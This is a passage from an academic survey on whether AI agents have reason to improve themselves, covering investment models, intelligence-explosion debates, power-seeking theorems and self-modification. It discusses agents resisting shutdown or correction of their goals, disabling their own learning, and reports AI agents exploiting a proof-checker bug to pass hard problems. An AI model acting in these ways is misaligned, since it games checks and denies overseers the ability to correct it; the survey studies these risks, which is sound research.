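If an agent goes ten periods without reward to raise its later reward by 5 percent, it receives 94.5 instead of 100 over 100 periods, and 1,039.5 instead of 1,000 over 1,000 periods. It breaks even at 210 periods. The repair program's ten days of study raise its output by a quarter and break even at 50 days, so they are worthwhile on the hundred-day contract but not on the forty-day one. Gallow's milk errand is an extreme case because it has only one reward, which the agent wants as soon as possible. At the other extreme, an agent that learns while it works may have a k close to 0, which makes almost any gain worthwhile.

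If there is no end date but the agent discounts later reward by γ per period, the condition becomes

γᵏ(1 + g) > 1

With γ at 0.99 and ten periods without reward, g must exceed about 10.6 percent, so the 5 percent improvement isn't worthwhile. If γ is the chance of surviving each period, the agent can expect to last only about 100 periods, even though it could go on forever. With γ at 0.999, a gain of just over 1 percent would be enough.

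The agent may not know g in advance. Suppose it has 150 periods and thinks that ten periods of study are equally likely to raise its reward by 10 percent or not at all. If it commits to all ten, it expects to earn 147, less than the 150 it would earn by working from the start. But if two periods of study would show whether study helps, it could stop early when it doesn't, and would expect to earn 151. So an agent that is unsure of its returns can have a reason to try out an improvement even when committing to it isn't worthwhile.

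Salib's argument adds a danger that the improved agent will have different goals. Let q be the chance that it does nothing at all for the old goal. The condition is now

(1 − q)(T − k)(1 + g) > T

The 5 percent improvement over 1,000 periods is worthwhile only if q is below about 3.8 percent. A longer future raises this limit only slightly, to about 4.8 percent at most, because the possible loss grows along with the possible gain. If a changed agent would work against the old goal, undoing 1 unit per period, q has to be below about 1.9 percent. Larger gains justify much more risk. If ten periods without reward doubled the agent's later reward, it should accept a chance of almost 50 percent that the improved agent would do nothing for the old goal.

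These figures show why an agent might test a change before making it. Suppose the 5 percent improvement has a 5 percent chance of ruining the agent's goals. Over 1,000 periods, the agent would expect to earn about 988 with the change, so it should decline. If five more unpaid periods of testing cut the risk to 1 percent, it would expect to earn about 1,024, so it should test the change and then make it. An agent with only 100 periods has no reason to test, because it shouldn't make the change even if it were perfectly safe.

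So far the only alternative to studying has been to work without improving. Suppose the agent could instead rent a tool that immediately raises its reward by the same 5 percent as studying, for a rent of 2 percent of the original reward. With 300 periods left, working without improving gives 300, studying gives 304.5, and renting gives 309. Studying is the best choice only when more than 525 periods remain. As in Gallow's point about becoming a billionaire, an agent can do better by improving itself than by doing nothing, and better still by doing something else.

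Most agents could study for longer. If the first ten periods of study raise reward by 10 percentage points, the next ten by 5, the next by 2.5 and so on, an agent with 200 periods should study for ten of them. With 1,000 periods it should study for 40, and with 10,000 it should study for 70. So an agent with diminishing returns and a very long future has good reason to improve itself, but it spends less than 1 percent of its time doing so.

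### Speeding up later improvement

Suppose an agent will go through several rounds of improvement, each lasting ten periods, before it earns any reward. It could first spend 20 periods finding a way to halve the length of every round. This saves five periods per round, so it is worthwhile only if the agent has more than four rounds ahead. With three rounds, it would wait 35 periods for its first reward instead of 30. With ten rounds, it would wait 70 instead of 100.

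Few agents do all their learning before they start work. An agent that faces unpredictable tasks is more likely to have to stop and learn whenever a new kind of task arrives. Suppose that learning each kind takes ten periods without reward, that the agent otherwise receives a reward of 1 per period, and that γ is 0.99. Halving its learning time would again take 20 periods without reward, giving up reward worth about 18 today. If a new kind of task arrives every 100 periods, the total time saved is worth less than 3 today. If one arrives every 20 periods, the savings are worth about 21, so the agent should learn to learn faster. The savings equal the lost reward when a new kind arrives roughly every 22 periods.

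This supports a narrower conclusion than the original argument. Acceleration is worthwhile only if the agent expects to need new skills often, and soon enough for the savings to matter. Uncertainty about which tasks will come isn't enough by itself.

Acceleration is worth much more if each improvement makes the next one easier. If the first round took ten periods and each later round took a tenth less time than the one before, the agent could in theory complete any number of rounds in under 100 periods. If each round instead took a tenth longer than the last, it could complete only seven rounds in 100 periods and 25 in 1,000. The debate about an intelligence explosion is mainly about whether AI systems would find further improvements easier or harder to make.

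### Gains that feed further gains

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) compares self-improvement with a nuclear chain reaction. A chain reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one further neutron on average, and dies down if it leads to fewer than one. In the first human-made critical reactor, in 1942, the average was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Similarly, Yudkowsky asks how much further improvement an AI gets when it uses the results of one improvement to make the next.

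Suppose a first round of improvement adds 10 units of capability. If each round adds 0.9 times as much as the last, the total never reaches 100, but if each adds 1.1 times as much, the fiftieth round alone adds more than 1,000. When this ratio is near 1, a small change in it can therefore greatly change how much capability the agent eventually gains.

Yudkowsky describes arguments for three positions on how much an AI could gain by improving itself. On the most pessimistic view, an AI that puts work w into improving itself gains only log(w). If w is 1,000, the gain is about 6.908 (using natural logarithms), and reinvesting it raises the gain only to 6.915. The middle view is based on the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially as people have reinvested discoveries and resources over decades. On this view, AIs might speed up that growth gradually. The most dramatic view is based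 on evolution. It didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains may not require exponentially more effort. People have also made all their discoveries without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, but an AI could do the equivalent.

Yudkowsky defends the dramatic view, though he calls the comparison with evolution "incredibly oversimplified". The economic evidence also has a weakness, since it all comes from a period when researchers' brains stayed about the same.

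A bounded agent can have reason to improve itself even if doing so wouldn't cause an intelligence explosion. If each round of improvement adds 0.9 times as much as the last, the total gain approaches ten times the first. An agent on a forty-day contract might have no use for an explosion even if it could set one off. The size of the returns mainly determines how long an agent with a long future should keep improving itself and how much danger it should accept to do so.

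### What an agent can improve on its own

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues that an AI would soon run into limits if it relied only on modifying itself. He uses Bostrom's model, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", or how hard the system is to improve. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. But recalcitrance may rise too, because a system will probably make the easiest improvements first. If it rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is roughly linear. For example, if effort equals I and recalcitrance equals 1 + I, where I is intelligence, then intelligence can never grow by more than 1 unit per unit of time.

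Benthall then looks at prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing data D:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) P(H) / P(D)

A predictor can improve in four ways. It can apply Bayes' rule more accurately, up to perfect accuracy. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could start with better prior probabilities for its hypotheses, but it has no intelligent way to choose them without data. Or it can get better data, which requires interacting with the world. Benthall concludes that an AI would mainly need faster hardware and more data, and that how hard these are to get depends on its environment.

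When Benthall posted *Don't Fear the Reaper* on LessWrong, one commenter objected that he had shown only that self-improvement must stop somewhere. The limit might be far above human ability, so it matters how much an AI could improve before reaching it. Another commenter pointed out that intelligence is largely the skill of finding good approximations when data and memory are scarce, so a real system could improve a great deal without getting close to perfect Bayesian reasoning. Benthall himself says his argument isn't decisive.

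The commenters seem right about this, and there is evidence that algorithms have had plenty of room to improve. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, cite estimates that the computation needed for a given level of image-recognition performance has fallen about threefold per year. Most of these gains came from human researchers who had data and could run experiments, so the figure doesn't show what an AI could achieve by reflection alone.

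Benthall's argument is more useful for predicting which kinds of self-improvement an agent would choose. An agent in the position he describes would still want to become more capable, but it would put more effort into getting hardware and data than into rewriting its code. Getting hardware and data counts as self-improvement in the broad sense, and it is easier for people to notice and control than code changes. Benthall suggests that regulators who control computing hardware and data storage may matter more to the future of AI than the people who design algorithms.

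An agent can sometimes produce its own data. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself and learning from the games, without any change to its basic design. This worked because its programmers had given it the rules, so it could simulate games perfectly. Genewein and colleagues expect similar methods to work wherever good simulators exist. But to learn how a new drug affects people, an agent has to wait for experimental results. Some evidence also suggests that systems trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output stop improving or get worse.

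### Will improvements become harder to find?

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, rejects the view that self-improving AIs would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and emphasizes how much growth this would require. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months, and becomes infinite after 18. At 2 percent growth a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years.

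Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but the productivity of their research fell by a factor of 18. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same problem because it comes from the subject rather than the people who study it.

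Bottlenecks could also slow improvement. If a tenth of a computation can't become faster, the whole computation can become at most ten times faster. A commenter on Benthall's post suggested that an AI could improve in about thirty separate ways, and that a fivefold gain in each would together give a factor of about 10²¹. That calculation assumes that the gains multiply freely. If some parts must wait for others, the slowest one determines the result.

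Finally, Thorstad argues that capability grows much more slowly than computing power. Researchers have applied exponentially more computation to chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and modelling oil reserves, but performance has improved at most linearly. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

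A linear gain can still be very valuable to the agent that makes it. In chess, 200 rating points raise a player's expected score against a formerly equal opponent from 50 to about 76 percent, and another 200 raise it to about 91 percent. A program designed to beat that opponent has a strong reason to gain the first 200 points and a weaker one to gain the next 200. Thorstad's evidence counts against endless acceleration, but many improvements could still be worth making. He also grants that falling research productivity may not greatly hinder advances just beyond current knowledge.

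Genewein and colleagues agree that research probably gets harder, but point out that the number of artificial researchers could grow very quickly. Training more human researchers takes years. Running 18 times as many copies of an AI researcher might take hours if a company took computing power away from other work, or weeks if it had to install new hardware. They estimate that effective computing power, which grows through better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, increases about tenfold per year. At that rate, a company could run 18 times as many copies after a little more than a year. This reply to the fishing argument applies only to the part of research that consists of thinking. Larger experiments still take time and equipment, however many researchers there are.

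*What Remains of the Singularity Hypothesis?* is one of several attempts to find a middle position.

That paper says the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that AI systems could still improve themselves enough in a short time to matter for safety. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) goes further, arguing that AI able to accelerate research could bring about a century of technological progress in a few years. Which is closer to the truth depends partly on how good AI systems are at research, which evaluators have begun to measure.

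### Obstacles and shortcuts

Genewein and colleagues list seven things that might slow progress beyond human-level AI. Developers could run out of good training data, or of money, chips and energy. Current kinds of neural networks might not be enough. Research could become too hard, and systems trained on human concepts might be unable to form new ones. Evaluators might be unable to tell whether very capable systems were still improving. Governments might slow development deliberately, perhaps after an accident. Each obstacle has possible remedies, such as simulated data or more efficient algorithms, and they leave open whether the remedies will overcome the obstacles.

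In the investment model, shortages of data and hardware increase k, the time spent on an improvement without reward, and harder research reduces g. Poor evaluation may be worse, because it also increases q. An agent that can't measure its own performance can't tell a real improvement from an apparent one. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Others copied the trick, while some objected and tried to alert the organizers. If an agent used that checker to choose between possible versions of itself, it might select the version that was best at exploiting the bug.

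Rapid progress elsewhere can also make self-improvement less worthwhile. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* points out that an AI gains a compounding advantage over its rivals only if improving itself is the fastest way to become more capable. Otherwise it may do better to use what others produce. Suppose an agent has 1,000 periods left, and spending ten of them on study, without reward, would raise its reward by 5 percent in every later period. If no outside help is coming, the study is clearly worthwhile. But if the agent's developers will release an update right after period 200 that brings the same gain without any study, studying now gives it only 190 periods of higher reward. The extra reward equals 9.5 periods of ordinary reward, less than the ten it gives up, so the agent should wait for the update.

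The faster developers improve their systems, the more often waiting will be the better choice. But waiting only helps with improvements that developers will supply. A general update might make the repair program better at reading error messages, but it wouldn't include the history of one small firm's computers, so the program would still have to study that itself.

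## What theorems about agents with unknown goals establish

The calculations so far assumed a known objective, such as repairing machines. Another group of theorems shows what most objectives would favour, without assuming a particular one. These theorems mainly concern keeping options open and gathering resources, so they are relevant to self-improvement only if an agent with more options can also achieve more.

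### Rearranging the rewards

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study optimal agents in Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions. A reward function gives each state a number. For any reward function, they consider every way of rearranging its numbers among the states and count how many favour each action.

Suppose an agent at a junction can turn left into a dead end, D, or turn right and choose among three other dead ends, A, B and C. It stays in whichever dead end it reaches and cares only about the reward there. If the four rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 ways to assign them. The agent turns left in the six where D gets the 4 and right in the other 18. Any four different numbers give the same result. If some rewards are equal, the agent may be indifferent, but turning right is still at least as good as turning left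 in at least three-quarters of the assignments.

The general proof works by pairing rearrangements. Whenever turning left is strictly better, swapping the rewards of D and A makes turning right strictly better, so at least as many rearrangements favour right as favour left. The same reasoning applies in larger environments if every option the agent has after one action has a matching copy among its options after the other. In Pac-Man, for example, dying at once leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible endings. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, at least for an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward, even though few resemble the game's usual score.

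The result depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose A, B and C lie beyond a hallway that has its own reward. An agent that cared only about the next step would compare the hallway with D, and half of the rearrangements of the rewards would favour the hallway and half D. The bias toward more options appears only when the agent also counts later rewards, as the first premise of the argument about learning agents requires it to.

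Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

(1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

where V*(s) is the value of the best policy starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being there already, and E averages over reward functions. The factor in front turns the discounted total into an average per step. If every state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, D has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The hallway has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

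The state with more power is not always the one that most goals favour. In one example, an agent can go to a state that leads to three final states, or to another that leads to only two of those three. The first has a power of 3/4 and the second 2/3. But an agent that knows its goal gains nothing from options it won't take, and going straight to the second state is optimal for two-thirds of the reward functions, because the first would be a detour.

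### Agents that do not optimize

The pairing argument also works for agents that aren't optimal, as long as rearranging the rewards can redirect their choice. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, call a decision procedure with this property retargetable. They prove that if one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, many such procedures are at least as likely to choose from the larger set as from the smaller one in at least n/(n + 1) of the rearrangements. At the junction n is 3, which again gives three-quarters.

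The result covers satisficers, which choose at random among all outcomes that reach some threshold. With rewards of 1 to 4 and a threshold of 3, a satisficer at the junction always turns right in half of the rearrangements and is equally likely to go either way in the other half. The result even covers an agent that always picks the worst outcome. That agent turns left only when D has the reward of 1, which happens in six of the 24 rearrangements. The bias comes from the number of outcomes on each side and doesn't require the agent to be rational.

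The result also depends on whether the agent values its actions or their outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider the start of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with five possible actions, and suppose that four of them are fatal. Most rearrangements favour one of the four fatal actions if the agent values its first action for its own sake, but favour the safe one if it values where it ends up. Gillen's objection to Gallow relied on the same distinction.

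They also treat training as a decision procedure that takes in a reward function and produces a trained agent. DQN, an early deep-learning method for Atari games, explored too poorly to leave the game's first room, so rewarding items in other rooms could not have taught it to fetch them. A method that could explore three more rooms would find a sword as well as the key in the first room. If the key were worth more, the trained agent would stay there, and if the developers swapped the two rewards, it would leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be easier to redirect, and will therefore produce power-seeking agents for most reward functions.

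Likewise, if the repair program never tried ten days of study during training, no reward for later repairs could teach it to study. With a training method that explored longer plans, the program might discover that studying helps, and many different rewards could then lead it to study.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, take account of the rewards an agent receives in training. They assume that training gives the agent a goal, and that this goal is consistent with those rewards. Under further simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. For example, if training never took the agent to A, B, C or D, its training rewards would not determine the value of any of them, and one could count rearrangements as before. But if training had included D and shown that it was the best of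 the four, the count would no longer apply.

### Resources that pay for themselves

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models resources directly. Its agent acts in a universe divided into regions, and its utility is the sum of the values it places on each region's final state. What the agent can do in a region depends on the resources it has allocated there. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that may need resources at first but returns at least as much as it uses and produces something extra.

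"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" considers an agent that doesn't care about some region but could get more resources out of it than it puts in, which the paper calls a "cheap lunch". It proves that if those extra resources would let the agent do strictly better elsewhere, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. The same is true if the agent does care about the region, as long as the most it could lose there is less than it would gain elsewhere. For example, if the extra resources were worth 5 elsewhere and the most it could lose in the region was 3, it would take them.

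The definition of a cheap lunch assumes the hardest step in the pursuit claim, that the agent gets back more resources than it uses. The model also assumes that the agent finds the best strategy, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares say is much like assuming it is omniscient. They suggest that bounded agents may have further convergent goals, such as acquiring computing power, learning facts that are hard to compute and becoming more rational. Their theorems don't cover these goals, which are largely the ones at issue in the argument about self-improvement.

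### Power as a choice of lotteries

Tarsney works with decision trees, which contain points where the agent chooses, points where chance determines what happens next, and a finite set of final outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent does at every choice point, which gives each outcome a probability. Tarsney calls these probabilities together a lottery. Roughly, an agent's position in the tree is more powerful if it offers a wider range of lotteries.

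The agent maximizes expected utility, but nobody knows its utilities. Tarsney draws them from a probability distribution that must meet three conditions:

- It is symmetric, so swapping the utilities of any two outcomes leaves the probability of the whole assignment unchanged.
- It is regular, meaning that it gives some probability to every region of possible utility functions, however small.
- It gives zero probability to agents that value all outcomes equally.

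Unlike Gallow's model, this model allows the utilities of different outcomes to depend on each other. A result counts only if it holds for every distribution that meets the conditions.

Suppose a ranking places one position above another and the agent must choose between them. Tarsney calls the ranking weakly convergent if a random agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher position, strictly convergent if it is always more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. There are four ways to make "a wider range of lotteries" precise, and they reach different grades:

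| Notion of power | What the stronger position offers | Grade of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery of the weaker position, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | Every lottery of the weaker position, with room to move away from it in any direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, after relabelling the outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, after relabelling the outcomes | Strict |

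Interiority comes closest to general capability. Suppose there are three outcomes, and an unskilled agent can give any one of them a probability of 0.5, leaving 0.25 for each of the others. With more skill, it could give its chosen outcome 0.8, leaving 0.1 for each of the others. Any agent that prefers some outcomes to others would rather have the skill. If its utilities are 1, 0.5 and 0, the skill raises its expected utility from 0.625 to 0.85, so it would accept up to about a 26 percent chance of the worst outcome to get the skill.

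Relabelling outcomes weakens the result because a position's extra lotteries may be useful only to agents that would have chosen that position anyway. In Tarsney's example, going up gives three outcomes probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down offers a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If we swap the labels of the first two outcomes, the lottery from going up matches the first of these, so going down gives more power in this sense. But agents go up if they prefer the first outcome to the second and down if they prefer the second, with or without the extra lottery.

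### Free knowledge and better thinking

Tarsney argues that Propositions 1 and 2, which concern inclusion and interiority, apply to gathering information. As in Good's theorem about free information, the agent can ignore what it learns, so it keeps all its old lotteries and may gain new ones. Tarsney extends this reasoning to cognitive self-improvement that lets an agent get more information from evidence it already has.

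When the fault comes from a cable with probability 0.6 and a driver with probability 0.4, a repair program without a test can make the chance of a repair anything from 0.4 to 0.6, by choosing one part or picking at random. With a perfect test, it can replace the part the test identifies, replace the other one or ignore the result, so it can make the chance anything from 0 to 1. Even a saboteur that wanted the machine to stay broken would benefit, since the test would raise its chance of success from 0.6 to 1. This is good support for the value claim because the advantage doesn't depend on wanting repairs.

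It gives less support to the pursuit claim. If the test takes a day, "repaired this morning" is no longer an available outcome, so the new range of lotteries doesn't include the old one. Tarsney accepts that nearly all real choices involve such trade-offs, so inclusion and interiority will seldom rank an agent's options exactly. But like Good's theorem, the results may still be useful approximations when the loss is small.

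The model also assumes that the agent is certain its utilities won't change and that it will keep maximizing them, so it doesn't address Salib's worry that self-improvement could change an agent's goals. The results therefore apply more readily to reading old fault reports than to retraining, where that certainty would be unjustified.

An agent might also have an intrinsic dislike of seeking power. Tarsney thinks allowing for such preferences would rule out absolute convergence, since a strong enough dislike could outweigh any advantage of having power. But if we know nothing about the agent, it is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it, so a bias toward power might remain. The same could be true of agents that like or dislike changing themselves.

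### Why no ranking covers every choice

Tarsney proves that, unless we assume more about the agent's goals, no single measure of power can rank every pair of positions and predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

The proof compares two positions that give an agent different kinds of control over ten possible outcomes. The first lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12 and leaves each of the others at 1/12. An agent that assigns utility 1 to nine outcomes and 0 to the tenth prefers the first position, where its expected utility is 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that assigns utility 1 to only one outcome and 0 to the rest prefers the second, where its expected utility is 1/4 instead of 1/9.

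We can treat the ten outcomes alike and still believe either that most agents are of the first kind or that most are of the second. These two beliefs lead to opposite predictions about which position most agents will choose. Regularity also requires giving some probability to other kinds of agent, but that probability can be as small as we like.

An agent deciding how to improve itself could face the same kind of choice. One course of study might teach the repair program to avoid a few disasters, and another might make it better at the hardest repairs. Which course would make it more capable depends on whether it finds most results acceptable or wants something rare. So we can't predict which course it will take just from knowing that it would like to be more capable.

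Tarsney points out that the problem matters less for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. Almost every agent would rank such power highly, and many would accept large risks to get it. In a world of many competing agents where none can hope for such power, the theorems would predict much less. Bostrom likewise thought the case for cognitive enhancement was strongest for an agent in a position to become the first superintelligence.

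### From more options to more capability

A simple inequality lies behind several of these results. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write it for two sets of feasible policies. If Π₂ contains everything in Π₁, then

sup V(π) over Π₂ ≥ sup V(π) over Π₁

where V(π) is the expected value of policy π and sup is the highest value the agent can reach or get arbitrarily close to. The inequality assumes a free expansion: the objective and environment stay the same, and each old policy remains available at its old value. Acquiring resources may take time or provoke other agents, and then these conditions fail. As Sienicki and Sienicki note, the inequality also leaves open whether a learned policy makes good use of the new options.

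A bounded agent can do worse with more options. Suppose it has one option worth 1 and gains nine worth 0. Because it judges options imperfectly, each new one has an independent 10 percent chance of looking better than the old one. If the agent takes whatever looks best, it will choose a worthless option about 61 percent of the time, and its expected result will fall from 1 to about 0.39, even though the best attainable value is still 1. An agent that knew how often it misjudged unfamiliar options would keep to the old one, but estimating its own error rate takes additional skill.

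Turner and colleagues discuss a related case in an appendix. If an agent goes left, half of its actions then lead to one final state and half to another. If it goes right, one action leads to a third final state, another to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. There are 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ actions, so an agent learning by trial and error would almost certainly never find the two that lead to the third and fourth states. With rewards drawn evenly from 0 to 1, an ideal agent would have a power of 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the left. An agent that hasn't found those two actions still has 2/3 on the left, but only 1/2 on the right.

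For this reason, they define a second kind of power based on the best policy the agent knows, which can grow while the environment stays the same. An agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2. Its power rises to 3/4 once it can reach three of the five final states, and to 5/6 once it can reach all five. This is much closer to self-improvement than turning right at a junction, because the agent gets better at using options that were already there. The result supports the value claim for a wide range of goals, but the second improvement adds only a third as much power as the first, and the calculation leaves out the time and effort that learning takes.

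### What the agent can see and compute

The argument about learning agents relies on limited computation and partial observation, but the theorems mostly leave out at least one of them. Turner and colleagues prove their main results for agents that see the full state and follow an optimal policy. They expect their conclusions to extend to partially observed environments and to imperfect agents, but do not prove it. Turner and Tadepalli do not require an optimal policy, but did not see how to apply their theorem to partially observed environments with infinitely many states. In Tarsney's trees, chance events can represent what the agent doesn't know, but the agent still knows the whole tree and finds the best strategy in it, however large the tree is.

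A result about Self-AIXI allows the agent to observe only part of its environment but assumes it has unlimited computation. Self-AIXI is a version of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its observations, gives more weight to simpler ones and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Self-AIXI predicts its own future actions instead of planning all of them.

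In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) interpret one term in the mathematics of Self-AIXI as a measure of empowerment, which is the amount of influence an agent's actions have on what it later observes. In a simple world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of observations the agent can reach. It would be 0 after turning left at the junction and about 1.1 in the hallway on the right. They conclude that Self-AIXI would seek power partly because of this term, and not only to secure later reward.

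That would be a more direct motive than instrumental convergence provides, but it is weak evidence about bounded agents. Self-AIXI matches AIXI's performance only in the limit and under suitable conditions. Like Hibbard's ideal agent, it has unlimited computation, so it would gain nothing from faster code or a second server.

### From most goals to actual agents

Thorstad makes three objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues, and thinks these objections also apply to many later results. One is that the theorems establish the wrong conclusion. Resisting shutdown would help an agent that was already trying to disempower humanity, but it isn't evidence that an agent would try. In the theorems, seeking power means only getting into a better position to achieve one's goals, which might include saving the whales. The theorems don't establish the claim about self-improvement either, because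 an agent that turns right at the junction keeps its options open without getting better at anything.

In his second objection, Thorstad imagines that developers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. In each state the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If D at the junction became ten such states, there would be 13 possible final states, and the agent would turn left in 10 out of 13 rearrangements instead of one out of four. Thorstad argues that either developers could solve the shutdown problem by teaching agents about Dreamland, or agents would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike, in which case counting states was never a good guide to behaviour.

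The best reply is to count only goals that are more realistic. In Turner and Tadepalli's example with the key and the sword, the reward depends on which items the agent holds, so all states with the same items have the same value. With goals of this kind, ten ways of counting sheep would be one outcome. But someone then has to choose, and defend, which features of the world an agent might care about. This is the sort of substantive assumption Thorstad says such arguments need.

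His third objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list would greatly increase the number of rearrangements that favour crime without making him much more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, a well-trained agent might be very unlikely to have most of the goals being counted.

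Turner and Tadepalli offer a partial reply by rearranging the rewards used in training as well as the values of a finished agent. If a different reward would have produced a different agent, a developer's mistake in choosing the reward could matter. Krakovna and Kramar add that several goals may fit the same training and lead to different behaviour later. These replies explain how an agent could come to have the other goals in the count, but not how likely each goal is. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions, which makes some rearrangements much more likely than others.

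The repair program's developers know a great deal about what they rewarded, so a theorem about unknown goals is useful only for what the training left open. A program trained on single days might come to care about that day's repairs, or about repairs at any time. Both goals fit the training equally well, but only the second gives the program a reason to spend ten days studying. Counting rearrangements can't show which goal it would learn.

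## Whether an agent can change itself and keep its goals and its ability to learn

The theorems about unknown goals treat an agent's goal as fixed once it has one. But an agent that can rewrite its own code might change its goal or damage its ability to learn. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) asked when it is safe to let a perfectly rational agent modify itself.

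In this model, every action has two parts. One part affects the world, and the other sets the policy or utility function the agent will use at the next step. The agent can make any change at any time and knows what each change would do. Its utility depends only on what happens in the world, so it neither gains nor loses utility just by changing itself.

### Judging the future by today's goal

Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether the agent uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future, and they compare three ways it could do so. A "hedonistic" agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. An "ignorant" agent judges the future by its present utility function, but assumes it will keep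 following its present policy whatever it does to itself. A "realistic" agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts how the changed agent would act.

Suppose the repair program makes 0.6 repairs a day on average, with γ at 0.99, so its future is worth 60 repairs. It could switch to an objective that gives it a score of 1 every day whatever happens, and from tomorrow it would then repair nothing. The three kinds of agent would value the two options like this:

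| Agent | Keep the objective | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 60 | 100 |
| Ignorant | 60 | 60 |
| Realistic | 60 | 0.6 |

The hedonistic program switches. Afterwards it may be indifferent to being shut down, or its only goal may be to survive and keep its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop. The ignorant program is indifferent to switching, so it might switch by accident, much as a Mars rover might drive into a rock and damage its own computer. The realistic program keeps its objective.

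Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of this last result. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by the original utility function, in the situations the agent reaches. Hibbard's earlier proof assumed that an agent changes its policy only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues don't assume this, so their agent may make changes that bring no benefit, but these changes are harmless.

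Keeping a goal fixed has drawbacks. If the designers made a mistake in the utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. It may also try to stop itself from learning. Suppose the designers let the repair program's utility function change so that it can learn what the firm cares about. If the program now thinks that printers matter most, it expects to do worse at fixing printers once it learns to put servers first, so it has a reason to turn off that kind of learning. An agent that sometimes tries random actions to learn about the world may also remove this habit, because random actions lower its expected utility. It could then be stuck with a mistaken model of the world.

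### Small mistakes that grow

No real agent always finds the best action. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) keep the same model but give the agent one of four imperfections. They then ask how much worse the agent could be doing at step t than if it acted perfectly from then on.

The most serious imperfection is making suboptimal choices. Suppose the agent's initial policy has an expected discounted total within ε of the best possible. By step t, its average loss can be as large as about

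min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

where 1/(1 − γ) is the most the agent could ever earn. If the repair program could earn at most one repair a day, then with γ at 0.99 this maximum is 100. With ε at one repair, the possible loss is 2.7 repairs after 100 days, 7.5 after 200 days and the full 100 after about 460 days.

Discounting causes this exponential growth. A loss of 100 repairs that begins in 460 days counts for less than one repair today, so the program may adopt a series of policies that ends in disaster. Tětek and colleagues construct a series in which each policy acts correctly and chooses the next one, until the series reaches policies that do the wrong thing forever. The first policy is still within ε of the best because the failure is far away.

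An agent that can't modify itself also discounts the future, but it keeps the same decision procedure. If that procedure comes within one repair of the best in every situation, the agent's loss never exceeds one repair. For the self-modifying agent, the limit on errors covers only its initial policy, and the policies it adopts later may have larger errors. Heavier discounting makes this worse. With γ at 0.95, the program could lose everything in about 60 days.

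The bound applies to the average loss, so an agent still has a small chance of losing everything much sooner. With γ at 0.99 and ε at 1, for example, it might make a change that has a 1 percent chance of ruining all its future work.

The other three imperfections don't get worse over time:

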